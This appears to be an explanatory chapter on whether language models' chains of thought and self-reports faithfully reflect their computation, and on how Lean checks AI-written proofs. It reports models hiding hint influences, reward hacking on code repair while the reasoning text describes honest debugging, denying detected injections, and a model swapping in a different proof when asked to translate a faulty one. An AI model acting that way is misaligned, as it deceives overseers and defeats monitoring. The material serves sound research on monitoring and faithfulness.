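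- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, so someone who knows the chain of thought has little uncertainty left about the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero, so someone who knows the chain of thought would learn almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt.
- Necessity: changing the chain of thought changes the answer.

A model's stated reasoning can be sufficient, complete or necessary without being the other two. If a model is given a hint and then writes a good argument for option C, the argument is sufficient because a reader can predict the answer from it. The argument is not complete if the hint also influenced the answer directly, and it is not necessary if the model would have answered C whatever it had written.

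To measure completeness and necessity, Jia and colleagues block attention between parts of the response. In one run, the answer can draw on the chain of thought but not directly on the prompt, and in another it can draw on the prompt but not on the chain of thought. They then calculate how far each run's probabilities diverge from the normal ones:

D = Σ p log₂(p / q)

Here p is the normal probability of an option, q is its probability with attention blocked, and the sum runs over the options. The table gives invented figures for two models answering a question with two options, one of which the prompt hints at.

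| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the hinted option, normally | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| With the prompt blocked | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| With the chain of thought blocked | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| D with the prompt blocked | 1.15 bits | 0.02 bits |
| D with the chain of thought blocked | 0.02 bits | 1.15 bits |

Model X takes the hinted answer almost directly from the prompt, without using its chain of thought, while Model Y relies on its chain of thought to reach an answer.

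Low divergence with the prompt blocked does not guarantee that the written reasoning includes everything that influenced the answer. While a model writes its reasoning, attention mixes information from the prompt into the vectors for the new tokens. The answer can draw on those vectors, so a hint in the prompt could affect the answer through the reasoning tokens without appearing in the text.

Jia and colleagues also used gradients, which measure how much the answer would shift if each token's vector changed very slightly. Reasoning is supposed to be more faithful when a larger share of this sensitivity comes from tokens in the chain of thought.

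### When measures disagree

Jia and colleagues checked their measures on the two models in the table of hint tests. Qwen3-8B had acknowledged far more hints than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, so it should rank as more faithful. It did on the sufficiency measure and the gradient-based measures, but the necessity measure that blocks the chain of thought ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B higher. With only two models, a measure that ranked them at random would get the order right half the time.

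The check also assumes that acknowledging hints is the right standard, which Zaman and Srivastava dispute. They applied other measures to chains of thought that fail the hint test, and many passed, including more than half in some models. They argue that an account can fail the hint test because it is incomplete rather than unfaithful. A network does many things in parallel, so any account of it in a sequence of sentences has to leave something out. They also found that models mentioned hints much more often when given a larger reasoning budget.

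Their distinction supports the generous reading of the stocking experiment, since a shopper can be right about the knit without mentioning the position. But how much an omission matters depends on what was left out. If Tom's explanation omits the accent, it omits the fact the applicant would most want to know.

Even researchers who agree on the hint test can get different results from the same responses, because they may disagree about whether a passage such as "the professor may be right, but let me check" acknowledges the hint's influence. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave acknowledgment rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that gave the user's opinion, agreement between methods fell as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect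 agreement.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, developed another measure. They identify which earlier steps logically support each later one, then calculate how much the model's predictions depend on steps that don't. Responses with more of this undisclosed dependence showed more uncertainty about the answer but were not consistently more likely to be wrong, so high accuracy doesn't show that a model's reasoning is faithful.

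No measure of faithfulness can serve as the standard for the others unless researchers know what the model really did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes one solution, designing tasks whose output shows which intermediate computations must have taken place. Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues built such tasks in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (2026).

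### Reasoning that the task requires

Much of this evidence comes from questions that a model can answer without writing out its reasoning, and Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that this explains the failures. If a model can compute its answer in a single pass through its layers, the text may be a rationalisation written after the answer is settled. When a task is too hard for that, the model has to use the text as working memory, so a reader can see the work.

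*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, similarly argues that a chain of thought, like a scratchpad, can be useful to a reader even if it omits some of the thinking. METR's researchers gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise feasibly answer. When a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text that the model was using it. METR concludes only that the text might be informative enough for monitoring in practice.

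Research on when a model settles on an answer largely fits this view. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning: probing its activations, making it answer immediately, and using a monitor that reads only the text so far. On easier questions, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning, while the text continued as though the question were open and the monitor could identify the answer only later. On harder questions, the probe and the monitor improved together as the reasoning went on.

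Some other findings look like evidence of early commitment but are ambiguous. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted small Qwen models 50 times from each step of their reasoning on mathematics problems and counted how often they reached a given answer. In one model, 24% of responses were likely to be correct from the first step onwards. Turning on its longer reasoning mode raised that share to 61%. Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins.

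But a model can be very likely to reach the right answer without having it yet. A competent student will very likely work out that 83 × 97 is 8,051, and she still has to do the multiplication. The same could be true of the models in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which predicts from the first few tokens of reasoning whether the final answer will be right. Making the model answer at once, as in *Reasoning Theater*, is the better test of whether it already has the answer.

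Du and colleagues also found that a reader cannot easily tell which steps matter. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. One of these passages did not change its chance of reaching its final answer, but the other, which uncovered a wrong sign in a point's position, raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Language models used as judges picked out the steps that mattered better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what was possible.

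The strongest evidence against the claim by Emmons and colleagues comes from tasks where the chain of thought was necessary. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, had models diagnose thyroid conditions from patients' records. They counted the reasoning as necessary when the model's chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it was below 1%. They then deleted one detail from the record, such as the patient's sex, and ran the model 1,000 or more times with and without it. If p₁ is the rate of correct diagnoses with the detail and p₀ the rate without it, the share of correct answers that the detail must have influenced is at least

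R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

For example, if the model is right in 50% of runs with the detail and 40% without it, R is (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.5, or 20%. If the reasoning uses the detail in only 1% of the correct responses, it discloses the detail in at most a twentieth of the cases where it should.

For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average, and a record of a query about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The model's reasoning almost never gave either as a reason. The reasoning in these cases can't be a rationalisation of an answer the model already had, because the model had almost no chance of giving that answer without it.

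Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model needed the text for something else, such as interpreting the blood tests, and added the influence of the patient's sex at the end. They let the model reason without the detail, then inserted it only at the point where the answer became settled. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and about 14% for the thyroxine query. Each detail must therefore have had most of its effect by biasing the reasoning, even though the reasoning did not mention it.

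Bürger and colleagues' result narrows the claim about necessity but does not overturn it. They expect a chain of thought to disclose a factor if the model has to devote many consecutive steps to it, as in planning complicated sabotage. A slight bias towards one diagnosis does not need such steps. They studied only harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion weights. Their method shows how often a detail mattered across many responses, but not whether it mattered in a particular one.

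Newer models may also need written reasoning for fewer tasks. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI researchers compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that newer ones increasingly solve hard problems without writing out detailed steps. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) states that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

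### Training models to state their reasons

Ordinary training does little to encourage a model to disclose what influenced its answer, because the reward usually depends on the answer itself. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, faithfulness improved modestly and then levelled off. When training instead led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

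In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) directly rewarded a model for disclosing what influenced its answers. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and predicts what the first would have answered without the cue. If the simulator is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. If it is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and the researchers train it on the rewritten version. The method allows the model to rely on the professor's opinion as long as it discloses this in its reasoning.

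A model could pass a careless version of this test by claiming that every cue had influenced it. Hase and Potts therefore scored the monitor that reads the reasoning by

√(share of influenced answers it detects × share of uninfluenced answers it clears)

If the monitor detects 80% of the influenced answers and correctly identifies 90% of the others as uninfluenced, it scores √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 85%. If the model cites the cue as a reason every time, the monitor identifies none of the uninfluenced answers and scores zero. Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always cites the cue would get a perfect score on their measure, because they can show when a detail had an influence but not when it had none.

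Training raised the monitor's score on cues by 35 points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and it worked better than instructing models to be faithful or having them reason for longer. The larger models that Hase and Potts tested were no more faithful than the smaller ones before training, but they gained more from it.

The gains did not extend far beyond cues. Hase and Potts also had the simulator predict answers to related questions, for example with "most" changed to "least", and training raised the simulator's accuracy by only 2 points. The improvement also did not carry over from cues that recommend an option to cues that advise against one. A model that had learned to report whatever influenced it should have improved on both tests. The training may instead have taught it to look for a recommendation and comment on it, which is useful for catching flattery but would miss influences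 that nobody thought to include in the training.

Jia and colleagues changed how training adjusts the weights, without changing the reward. One of their methods blocks the answer's attention to the prompt while the algorithm calculates the adjustment, so training mainly strengthens the path through the chain of thought. In one test, a model had to repair faulty programs and could cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. An ordinarily trained model could cheat this way while its text described a genuine search for the bug. The new methods made such cheating more visible in the reasoning and, in some settings, made models less likely to follow wrong hints. The experiments used models with up to 12 billion weights.

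Any of these methods can improve a score without improving what it is meant to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that models trained on one measure of faithfulness may not do better on others. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, treat faithful reasoning as one case of a broader aim, agreement between a model's descriptions of its behaviour and the behaviour itself. They point out that training can bring about this agreement by changing either the descriptions or the behaviour. If Tom were a model, engineers could train him to admit that he rejects applicants for their accents, or to decide by the licence, as he claims to do.

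## Whether a model can observe its own processing

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when a user asks it to add 36 and 59. If the user asks how it did the sum, it describes the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing the 5, carrying the 1, and adding it to 3 and 5. Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced the actual computation in the 2025 study that also found the model's known-name features. Some features estimated the sum at about 92, while others worked out in parallel that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The model combined these results to get 95.

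The model probably learned its explanation of addition from the many descriptions of carrying digits in its training text. It learned how to do addition separately, and pre-training does not reward a match between the explanation and the method the model uses.

Introspection is a system's report on its own internal state that is caused by that state, not inferred from outside evidence. The model's explanation that it carried does not meet this definition. Even if the model did carry, the explanation would not be introspection as long as the model would have given it whatever its activations had been. A model that correctly describes itself as a transformer is usually not introspecting either, because it is repeating what it learned in training. Hint tests can show that written reasoning omits an influence on the answer, but not whether the model could have found that influence by examining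 its own state.

### Predicting its own behaviour

People seem to know some things about themselves, such as what they are thinking about, that others can only infer. Philosophers call this privileged access. Felix Binder and colleagues tested language models for it in 2024. They trained one model, A, on a record of its own behaviour to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, such as whether it would continue a certain list with a word whose second letter is a vowel. They trained another model, B, on the same record to predict A's behaviour. If A had only that record to go on, B should have predicted A's behaviour equally well, but A did better.

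Siyuan Song and colleagues offered a simpler explanation in 2025. Models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and A resembles itself most. These invented figures show how that could produce the result.

| Model predicting A | Resemblance to A | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| A itself | Identical | 80% |
| A twin, trained like A from different random weights | Very close | 79% |
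| B, a different kind of model | Moderate | 65% |

Resemblance to A, rather than privileged access, accounts for nearly all of the 15-point gap between A and B, because the twin does almost as well as A without access to A's activations. Song and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction beyond what resemblance would produce. In one of their tests, models' answers about which sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched the probabilities from very similar models.

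Song and colleagues also proposed a stricter definition of introspection, which requires a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same computation or less. A model that reads its earlier responses and concludes that it is long-winded doesn't meet this definition, because an outsider could do the same.

### Inserting a concept into the activations

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) distinguishes reporting a current internal state from predicting one's own behaviour, which he calls self-modelling. To test for such reporting, he put a known state into the model and asked the model about it. He first published the experiments online in October 2025.

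To find the activation pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer just before the response. He then subtracted the average activations for 100 other words:

v = a(bread) − average a(other words)

The result, v, is a concept vector. To inject the concept, he added a multiple of it to the activations while the model processed a different prompt:

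h′ = h + s · v

Here h is the normal activation vector and s is the strength of the injection. If v = (2, 0), h = (0.5, 2) and s = 2, the new vector is (4.5, 2).

The researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half of the trials. They then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. They started the injection just before this question and continued it while the model wrote its response.

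Lindsey set four criteria for introspective awareness:

- accuracy: the model's description of its state is true;
- grounding: if the state had been different, the description would have changed accordingly;
- internality: the state influences the description inside the network, and not through text that the model has already written;
- metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in the state, and does not merely turn the state into words.

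Internality excludes a model that infers it is preoccupied with bread from the sentences it has just written about bread. The last criterion excludes a model that names a concept without first registering anything about its own state. Suppose a researcher stimulates the activations for "love" and asks the model what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the stimulation then makes "love" the most probable next word. Asking whether there is an injected thought makes this less likely, because a vector for bread should make "bread" more probable, but not "yes". Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

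A response counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

The model often failed to detect weak injections, while very strong ones made it incoherent or dominated its response. Sometimes the injected concept affected the text even as the model denied detecting it. After an injection of "ocean", the model once responded, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

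Lindsey checked several other explanations on Opus 4.1.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Injection makes the model more likely to answer yes to anything | Inject concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment | No increase in yes answers |
| The model answers yes so that it can go on to mention the concept | Invite it to discuss any concept it likes if it detects nothing | 18% detection in 50 trials |
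| Any disturbance has the same effect | Inject random vectors | Detection in 9 of 100 trials, at four times the usual strength |

With these success rates, a report of an injected thought is much more informative than a denial. Suppose a researcher injects a thought in 50 of 100 trials, and the model reports an injection in 10 of those 50 and denies one in the other 90 trials. All 10 reports are correct, but 40 of the 90 denials are wrong, so a denial lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

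### A thought or a disturbance

A model might detect that something has disturbed its activations without observing any particular thought, just as a smoke alarm detects smoke without detecting what is burning. Lindsey's results suggest that this often happens. Subtracting a concept vector triggered detection about as often as adding one, although a subtracted vector has no obvious meaning. The model then named words such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", with no discernible pattern.

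When a researcher injects the vector for a real concept, such as bread, the model often names the concept correctly. This is weak evidence that the model observed the concept, because the injection continues during the response and makes the concept's name more likely. Once the model has said that it notices an injected concept, the vector can lead it to say "bread" even if it observed nothing.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested this explanation by injecting 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They argued that if the models observed the injected concept, their wrong guesses should at least resemble it. Instead, 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected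 concepts.

Lederman and Mahowald also changed naming and detection by different amounts. In one version, they replaced the model's earlier "Ok" with the word for the concept they were about to inject. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points, but its detection rate by at most 11.4. In another version, they stopped the injection before the model began to respond, and correct naming fell sharply. They concluded that models detect an anomaly by one process and guess its content by another. Nisbett and Wilson gave a similar account of people, who may notice that something has affected them and then invent an explanation.

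Their controls also show that Qwen sometimes answers yes without detecting an injection. At many layers, injection made Qwen as likely to report an injected thought in a different model as in itself. At one layer, Qwen answered yes more often when the question was about itself. But with a strong injection at that layer, it also answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Detection rates at that layer were higher than these, so Lederman and Mahowald still think some of the detection is real.

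In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) offer evidence that models do have some access to content. They injected one of nine concepts into the earlier part of a conversation and measured how much information the model's later probabilities gave about which concept it was. With a helpful prompt, the probabilities gave 1.05 bits, whereas identifying the concept every time would require log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this result does not clearly separate recognition of a concept from the tendency of an injected vector to make its own name more probable.

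### Results on open models

Experiments on open models confirm that models other than Claude can detect injections. The rates below count any report of an injection, whether or not the model named the right concept, so they are not comparable with Lindsey's 20%. The figures for Google's Gemma come from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

| Study | Model and conditions | Detected | False alarms |
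|---|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B, best layer | 53.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma3-27B, base model | About 40% | 42.3% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma3-27B after post-training | 10.8% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | The same, with its tendency to refuse suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

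The base model could not tell when there was an injection, because it reported one about as often when there was none as when there was. To find when the ability appears, the researchers tested another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, at successive stages of training. The ability appeared only when developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, not when they trained it on good examples alone.

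The Gemma results also show that a model can detect an injection and still deny it. Post-training discourages models from claiming to have thoughts, and suppressing the direction associated with refusal raised the detection rate nearly sixfold. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found something similar in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Its output denied the injections, although its middle layers carried a clear sign of them that weakened in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

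The mechanism in Gemma resembles the one that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku decline questions about unfamiliar names. By default, one group of features produces the answer "no". Features in earlier layers respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress that group, which allows the model to answer "yes". Naming the concept relies mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, as we would expect from Lederman and Mahowald's account.

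The researchers also tested whether injections merely push activations along a single direction that favours "yes". If so, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger detection, since one would push towards "yes" and the other away from it. But for 23.3% of pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, the difference between the two vectors and the opposite of that difference both triggered detection.

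In smaller models, a bias towards "yes" can account for the whole effect. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injecting a concept into Llama 3.1 8B raised the probability of "yes" by almost the same amount on the question about injected thoughts as on factual questions whose answer was no. Using two measures designed to avoid this bias, it found that models with 2 to 3 billion weights could introspect reliably, while models with 1 billion did no better than chance.

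### Which representations a model can put into words

A person can say what she plans to buy but not how her brain keeps her upright. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses this contrast to introduce a similar division in language models. The research behind it, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looks for the activations that a model can report.

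Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words the model writes now or later:

scores = W · J · h

Here h is the activation vector, J is the average effect of a small change in h on the final layer, and W converts the final layer's vector into a score for each token. (The formula omits a rescaling step.) Averaging over 1,000 prompts removes effects specific to one prompt, so a high score means that the activations dispose the model to write that word in suitable contexts. For example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. "Orange" had the highest score at several layers, although the model wrote only the sentence.

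At any moment, only a few dozen words are active in this sense. The part of the activations that represents them, which the researchers call the J-space, accounts for about 6% to 7% of the variation in a typical concept vector. To test whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activations, they swapped one concept for another in each separately.

In one test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. In the other, it had to answer a question with an unstated intermediate step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" The intermediate step here is "spider", and replacing it with "ant" should change the answer from 8 to 6.

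| What the researchers swapped | The new item became one of the five most probable answers | The answer to the two-step question changed as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own vectors for the two words | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the model's representation | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the representation | 5% | 28% |

The naming result follows partly from the method, since the lens picks out activations by their effect on words. The two-step questions are stronger evidence that the J-space does more than prepare output, because "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer.

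Some information guides the output without passing through the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. Asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A model can therefore use a fact correctly in one task while misreporting it in another.

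This division may help explain the failed account of addition. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. A model might therefore be able to report its intermediate results even if it cannot report the process that turned 4 and 17 into 21. The researchers did not test this, and their swaps worked poorly for number words. The lens, like sparse autoencoders, lists concepts without showing how they combine.

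### Which self-reports have support

The best-supported reports that models make about their own processing are limited, such as a report that something unusual has happened in their activations. In favourable conditions, some models detect such a disturbance with few or no false alarms. Reports of a concept in the J-space also have support, because changing the concept changes the report, but a model can sometimes make these reports without representing its own state.

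Models can also report some preferences acquired through training. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. This might not be introspection, since training could have strengthened a single representation of risk that affects both the choices and the description. A result from Dillon Plunkett and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They trained GPT-4o to choose between options using randomly chosen weights for the options' attributes. For example, a model might learn to weight a flat's size twice as heavily as its price. The model could then report the weights fairly accurately without seeing its own choices, and further training improved its reports.

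Reports of feelings have much less support. When the researchers suppressed the strongest parts of the J-space, Claude used less language about experience when describing itself. But it also used less when describing a person waiting by the phone for bad news, so such language need not come from observing its own state. Opus 4.1 also described some injected concepts as "overly intense", but Lindsey's experiments cannot show whether such details are true.

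Explanations of why a model gave a particular answer need separate evidence, because detecting a concept is easier than identifying what caused an output. Lindsey comes close to testing this in an experiment that asked Claude which word came to mind as it read an unrelated sentence. He wrote the answer "bread" in Claude's place, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually replied that the word was an accident. When he had also injected the concept of bread into its activations while it read the sentence, it more often said the word was intentional. Injecting the concept only after the answer had no such effect, so the model seems to have checked the word against its earlier activations. But it invented the reason it gave for having thought of bread, as people did in the experiments on choice blindness.

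## Justifying an output without relying on the model's own account

If a model may have invented its explanation, a person needs some other reason to accept its answer. Checking the computation by hand is impractical, because a model with 7 billion weights does roughly 7 billion multiplications to produce one token. At one multiplication per second, checking them would take about 220 years.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called this condition epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person if she does not know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if nobody with human abilities could know them all. A process can be opaque without being secret. An engineer with a copy of the weights can look up any number in the network but still cannot take in the whole computation.

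An opaque process can produce an output that is easy to check. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone given the answer 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication, without knowing how it was found.

### What Lean checks

Proof assistants allow this kind of check for mathematical proofs. In Lean, a widely used one, a proof is an object that a program can inspect. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To prove that "A and B" implies "B and A", an author writes a function that takes the pair (a, b) and returns (b, a).

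A small program called the kernel then works out what each part of the function proves. Since b proves B and a proves A, the pair (b, a) proves "B and A", and the kernel accepts the function. If the author had forgotten to swap a and b, the kernel would have rejected it. The kernel checks research proofs the same way, though they are far longer.

The kernel's check doesn't depend on where a proof came from, so it works even if a language model found the proof by guesswork. An auditor still has to trust the kernel, the computer it runs on and Lean's logic. By Löb's theorem, that logic cannot prove its own soundness if it is consistent. The auditor should also check that the proof adds no axioms of its own and never uses the keyword "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof.

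### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Before Lean can check a proof, someone has to translate the theorem into Lean's language. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, shows how easily this can go wrong. Here are two attempts:

- For every even n > 2, there are numbers p and q such that p and q are prime and p + q = n.
- For every even n > 2, there are numbers p and q such that if p and q are prime, then p + q = n.

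The first is Goldbach's conjecture. The second is trivial, because we can let p be 4. Since 4 is not prime, the "if" clause is false, and logicians count a conditional with a false "if" clause as true. Lean would accept this proof, even though it proves nothing about Goldbach's conjecture. The kernel cannot detect the mistake because it has only the formal statement and nothing to compare it to. This difference between what people meant and what the formal statement means is the formalisation gap.

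Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader of the ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 had to compare twelve formal statements with the originals instead of checking 249 pages of argument. But a short statement can depend on many definitions, and an error in any of them changes the statement's meaning.

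People can also disagree about whether a formal result is the one they were promised. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. Proving this is one part of a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post by one hostile critic, argues that the Lean code establishes only "weak existence", which the official problem description excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties. If he is right, Lean's kernel accepted a valid proof of a weaker result than the announcement suggested, and running Lean again would not reveal the difference.

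### When the checked proof differs from the published one

Even if the formal statement is right, the proof that Lean checked may not be the proof that people read, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) explain in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. A model translating a written proof typically revises its Lean version until the kernel accepts it. The kernel tests whether the Lean version proves the theorem, but not whether it follows the original argument, so the model can repair an error or substitute a different proof.

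Researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, although the original expression equals 1. The correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). Instead of translating the faulty proof into Lean, the model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors. Anyone who knew only that Lean had accepted the supposed translation would have concluded that the written proof was sound.

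Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result uses m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

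They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean code may therefore prove the theorem even though the published argument remains unchecked. A mathematician who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true is in much the same position as someone reading an unfaithful chain of thought.

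Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical English is harder than determining whether any given program stops. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a method that works in all cases. People can still compare a particular paper with its Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues did this, but found it very slow.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model, about 372 mathematical problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 problems (34%) with Lean code. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. OpenAI had promised to add more formal proofs, which may explain the difference. Leech and colleagues also wrote that nobody had yet confirmed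 that the formal statements matched the original problems.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts.

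Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results without Lean proofs, which need human readers. The article also reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean specialist, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

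Some manuscripts are also hard to understand. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. A valid Lean proof would assure him that the formal statement was true, but it might not help him understand why.

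### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar argument in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They reduced the problem to almost 2,000 cases and used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to check them.

Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changes what counts as a proof. Mathematicians had expected to be able to go through a proof from beginning to end. Nobody could do that here, so belief in the theorem depends partly on evidence that computers are reliable, which comes from experience, as evidence does in physics.

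Tymoczko imagined Martians whose greatest mathematician, Simon, published many brilliant proofs and then began to announce results too complicated for anyone else to check. The other Martians came to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that citing a computer had the same form as citing Simon, and that the difference is how good the grounds are for trusting each.

The philosopher Paul Teller replied that surveying is a way for people to check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. On his view, Appel and Haken found a new way of checking proofs but did not change the concept of proof. People who check a long proof by hand also depend on memory and on colleagues, both of which can fail.

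In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the theorem in the proof assistant Coq. Nobody can survey this proof either, but readers need to trust only a small general-purpose kernel and a formal statement of the theorem, instead of programs that Appel and Haken wrote for the purpose. A manuscript with a Lean proof has the same kind of support if someone has checked its formal statement. If a manuscript has no Lean proof and no expert has managed to read it, accepting it is closer to accepting a result because "Simon says". It has less support than Appel and Haken's proof, because they knew what their program was doing at each step.

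### Whether the cited page supports the claim

For ordinary facts that can't be formally proved, such as a museum's opening time, an assistant can cite a web page for the user to read. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check the citations of four AI search products. The citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Answers that people rated as more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations.

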